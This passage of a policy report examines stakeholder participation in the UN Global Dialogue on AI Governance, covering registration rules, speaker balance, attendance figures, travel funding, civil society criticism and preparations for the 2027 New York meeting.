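States have a more reliable route, because paragraph 1 has the Panel's Co-Chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". About 30 states, four groups of states and the Holy See spoke at the first such exchange, on 19 June, but no company, NGO or university did. States had three minutes each and groups had five, and the chair invited them to send further questions in writing. The European Union proposed subjects for the Panel's short thematic briefs, including AI's effects on children and the environment. Ressa replied that the Panel had discussed briefs on both.

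However, states cannot dictate the Panel's findings. The UN says the findings do not need its approval, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The UN staff who support the Panel do not direct its scientific work.

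## The first Dialogue in Geneva and the preparation of the second

Resolution 79/325 left the organisers to decide how stakeholders would register, speak and contribute, and they had to start within a month of its adoption. The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025 at a three-hour meeting in New York. The United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), the concept note for the event, gives 17 September as the deadline for organisations to register and say whether they wanted to speak. The organisers then chose stakeholder speakers from those who had registered, but the note gives no criteria for how they chose.

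It did, however, place stakeholders' statements at regular intervals among those of states, whereas in the Global Mechanism on cyber security stakeholders speak after states, if time allows. UN meetings often run late, so people at the end of the list can lose their turn. All seven speakers in the opening segment came from governments or the UN, but the programme listed Joon Baek of the group Youth for Privacy for the closing summary.

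### The consultations and the spring letter

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first full Dialogue. They consulted stakeholders on the Dialogue's topics for months, although the resolution did not require it. From January 2026 there were thematic, regional and online consultations, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). At one on 18 March, the civil society initiative MAP-AI gave a statement that it later published as *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026). Another, at UNESCO's headquarters on 17 April, covered the main topics and the drafting of the Co-Chairs' summary, according to the UNESCO Chair at AUP's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

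Governments, organisations and individuals also sent 1,532 written submissions by 30 April, and the UN put them online. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group. ITU reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

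It is hard to tell how far these submissions shaped the agenda. The Co-Chairs proposed thematic clusters on 1 April, a month before the deadline for submissions, in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* (2026). On its website, the UN attributes the clusters to feedback from member states in one answer and to consultations that included stakeholders in another. In the final programme, safety came third of the four clusters, after opportunities and capacity. Aneja and Gupta saw this order as a sign that the UN assumes more access to AI is always desirable. But safety had three hours, the same as every other cluster.

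On 16 April, civil society organisations wrote to the Co-Chairs about participation. More than 40 backed the letter, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue*. The version in Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has 32 signatories, including Global Partners Digital and ARTICLE 19. The organisations asked for at least half of the time to go to non-governmental participants, in sessions where these participants and governments could answer each other directly. They also wanted a civil society liaison to support the Co-Chairs, including with the summary, and money for travel and internet access. They asked the UN to publish reports after the meeting explaining how it had dealt with contributions.

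The letter did not ask for an accreditation procedure or a definition of "relevant stakeholders". Its signatories were apparently less worried about being admitted than about what they could do once admitted.

### Who could get in

In an open letter on 20 May, the Co-Chairs invited all relevant stakeholders to register by 25 June (United Nations, 2026). The registration page set the same conditions for NGOs, universities and companies (United Nations, 2026). Each representative had to upload a copy of a passport or identity card and a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or of the relevant department. The organisers reviewed every registration before confirming it.

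These conditions were much less demanding than those for the UN's usual special accreditation, and NGOs with consultative status had no advantage. But attendees needed a formal affiliation, which excluded independent researchers and informal community groups without a letterhead. The consultations were more open, because individuals could send written submissions.

The page does not mention any right for states to object to an applicant. It describes no step in which governments see the list of names and gives no deadline for objections. Governments could still apply private pressure. Participants who met the day after the Dialogue complained about several aspects of the process. The published account of their meeting includes no case of a state blocking an organisation, although anyone who had been kept out was less likely to be in Geneva to complain.

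The organisers' review therefore determined who could attend. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1* (Richardson, 2026) described a closed meeting of delegates whom the UN had reviewed beforehand, although the public could watch the main sessions online. The registration page gives no criteria for the review and no way to appeal. More than 1,000 stakeholder entities attended, so the organisers evidently used their discretion generously, but the UN's account of the meeting does not include the number they turned away.

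### Who spoke

The organisers invited the panel speakers. According to the United Nations programme, states and stakeholders could also sign up in advance to speak after the panels in the thematic discussions, and their points would be considered for the Co-Chairs' summary.

Each of the four thematic discussions had one co-chair from a government and one from a stakeholder organisation. Candidates could put themselves forward until 28 May. The United Nations asked states to offer a minister or someone of similar rank, and stakeholders a senior representative. Gabon's digital minister co-chaired the first discussion with a co-founder of the software company Yellow.ai, and a minister from Trinidad and Tobago co-chaired the second with the head of DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats. Costa Rica's representative co-chaired the third, on safety, with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership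 on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies. Resolution 79/325 does not provide for these posts, so the organisers gave stakeholders more than the text required.

The table counts the speakers named for three sessions on 6 July in the programme published as the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It includes the co-chairs of the thematic discussions and uses the post the programme lists for each person. It does not cover late changes or remarks from the floor.

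| Session | Governments | Stakeholders | UN and other intergovernmental bodies | Panel members and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder plenary | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Thematic discussion 1: opportunities | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Thematic discussion 2: AI divides | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 18 | 7 | 5 |

Stakeholders had twice as many places as governments in these sessions. Roughly half of the 18 came from companies or business associations, including Google, Alibaba Cloud and the ICC. Two signatories of the spring letter, Derechos Digitales and Women At The Table, also had places on the panels.

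Other sessions favoured governments. Governments had three and a half hours of plenary time to themselves over the two days, compared with one hour for the multi-stakeholder plenary on 6 July. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the first panel on safety had two government representatives, an official from the EU's data protection authority, a member of the Panel and a representative of one company, Infosys, but no one from an NGO.

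The closing plenary, which the organisers called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", mixed the two groups. The transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows Tammsaar giving the floor in turn to Chile's minister of science, the head of the non-profit Current AI, a Russian deputy minister, and a researcher from a university in Senegal. Another signatory of the spring letter, the Association for Progressive Communications, gave a keynote there, which it published as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Chima, 2026).

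Even governments ran short of time. Their three and a half hours would have been enough for only 70 of the 163 delegations, even if every speaker had kept to three minutes. At the close, López said she hoped there would be more time in future to hear everyone.

### How many people took part, and who paid for them

The UN counts over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder entities. The Co-Chairs' summary gives the same figures, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

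Tammsaar gave different figures. At the closing ceremony, he said that over 4,200 people had registered, from 1,800 entities and almost 170 member states. The next day he mentioned over 100 countries, 1,800 entities and 2,200 participants, according to the *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) by the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with NGOs, academics and investors. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by FES, a German foundation that helped pay for travel, puts attendance at around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries.

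Most of the gap probably arises because one count covers registrations and the other covers attendance. The 1,800 entities may also include ministries and UN bodies. The difference between registration and attendance does not explain the figure of 2,200 participants, which could be a mistake by the speaker or the note-taker. The UN's figures are the safest to use, but they do not show how many of the 1,000 entities were companies and how many were civil society groups. CADE also includes international organisations in that total, although the UN does not normally count them as stakeholders.

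Four donors supported travel for participants from developing countries: the ASEAN Foundation, Slovakia's foreign ministry, and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The UN's secretariat for the Dialogue selected the recipients after a global call. None of the donors is an AI company, so the fear that companies would fund the forum that discusses them did not come true in this case. The UN names the donors, as paragraph 11 requires, but doesn't give the amounts or the number of recipients. Without the number of recipients, outsiders cannot judge whether the support substantially changed who came.

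### What participants criticised

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) of 31 July, five civil society coalitions praised the Co-Chairs' "careful stewardship" and called the Dialogue an important start, but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. López had already accepted much of this criticism on 8 July, when she and Tammsaar answered questions at the participants' meeting. She said that Indigenous Peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers, and urged stakeholders to organise so that they would be there next time. This puts much of the work of organising on the groups with the least money. The organisers could help by offering more interpretation and reserving some of the travel funds for these groups.

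The coalitions also found few opportunities for governments and stakeholders to engage with each other directly. The number of stakeholders on the programme does not measure this. The moderator of the first safety panel had 25 minutes for five people and held them strictly to three minutes per answer, which left little time for a minister and an NGO to disagree and reply. In the closing plenary, the speakers recorded in the transcript mostly read statements one after another. On this point, the coalitions' description is more accurate than the UN's, which presents the Dialogue as a place for "meaningful conversation".

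Some complaints concerned the organisation. The coalitions asked the secretariat to confirm speakers explicitly and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. They also wanted clearer information about the role of the thematic discussions' co-chairs, and other ways to contribute for people who could not attend or get the floor. At the participants' meeting, several civil society groups said they had been given no chance to engage at all, and some described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Participants also asked how the organisers chose contributors. This question is the most pressing because the resolution does not address selection, but the Co-Chairs did not answer it in the remarks reported by the Global Network Initiative.

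Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, objected more fundamentally that high-level officials still largely set the Dialogue's terms. They welcomed the consultations, which had let participants suggest how the Dialogue should work, but called for formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape its priorities and recommendations. Aneja had spoken on a panel in Geneva, so she was criticising a process she had taken part in. Mosquera (2026), in *Participation Doesn’t End When the Room Closes*, argued similarly from Ecuador that participation should include a say in how problems are defined and should continue after the meeting.

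Aneja and Gupta also objected that the Dialogue hardly discussed the use of AI in war or domestic surveillance. The resolution excludes military AI, which explains the lack of discussion about war, but it does not exclude surveillance, which falls easily under human rights. They also considered the absence of the United States a serious weakness, although American organisations, including Google and the US Council for International Business, had speakers on the first day.

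### What the spring letter achieved

| Request in the letter | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the time for non-governmental participants | Nearly half of the named speakers in three sessions, but governments had 3.5 hours of plenary time to themselves | Partly |
| Sessions where stakeholders and governments answer each other | Mixed panels with short speaking limits; little direct exchange, according to the coalitions | Mostly not |
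| A civil society liaison for the Co-Chairs | No such post in the UN's description of who ran the Dialogue | Apparently not |
| Consultations in different regions | Regional and online consultations took place, and the coalitions asked for them to continue | Yes |
| Financial support for travel | Four donors contributed; number of recipients not public | Partly |
| Reports on how the UN dealt with contributions | Submissions are online, and ITU reported the main priorities of different groups | Partly |

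The organisers were most willing to meet requests that widened participation, such as holding regional consultations. They did less about requests to give stakeholders a continuing role or make their influence traceable.

The Co-Chairs' summary shows how hard it is to trace influence. It lists four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement". Stakeholders can cite this last phrase when they ask for a place in New York. The summary also includes a point civil society had made, that countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it. But governments had ranked capacity-building first in their submissions, so the point may have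 come from them.

In their July report, the coalitions had asked for the summary to state that international human rights law already applies to AI, adopt a precautionary approach as the baseline, and call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance. None of the four areas of convergence includes these demands. The Co-Chairs may still have considered them, because an area of convergence is supposed to reflect what most participants agreed on, and many governments would have resisted a ban. A published explanation of how the Co-Chairs had weighed the contributions, as the spring letter requested, would have shown whether they did.

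### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea, as its Co-Chairs.

Williams and Cha have more to do than the first Co-Chairs and less time. Tammsaar said that the first Co-Chairs' teams had worked on the Geneva meeting for 249 days. The new Co-Chairs had 199 days between their appointment and the opening in New York, and they must also lead the consultations in which states are to agree on common understandings. The resolution does not specify how stakeholders should submit contributions to those consultations.

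By early December there was no public plan for this. The UN's official page for the 2027 meeting, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives the dates, the names of the Co-Chairs and a way to sign up for updates. In mid-November the Center on International Cooperation said the new Co-Chairs were still shaping a roadmap. The UN says it opens a portal for written submissions and holds regional consultations before every Dialogue, but it describes these as ways to inform the agenda and discussions. Stakeholders who want to influence the common understandings need to know whether they can use the same portal to comment on them, and whether it will close before states have settled the main points. They would also benefit from seeing drafts, since they cannot comment usefully on a text that only governments have read.

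The civil society coalitions urged the new Co-Chairs to consult on the agenda earlier, by attending the Internet Governance Forum. The Forum is a yearly UN meeting open to all stakeholders and falls about halfway between the two Dialogues. The coalitions also asked the secretariat to help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South.

In New York, visas could affect who can attend more than any rule in the resolution. The United States, which stayed away from Geneva and voted against the Panel's appointment, decides who may enter the country. Under its 1947 Headquarters Agreement with the UN, it must not impede travel by representatives of NGOs with consultative status or by other people whom the UN invites on official business. Consultative status, which made no difference to registration in Geneva, could therefore help an NGO whose staff have trouble getting a US visa.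 A company, university or NGO without that status would need the UN to treat its registration as an official invitation and the United States to accept it as one.
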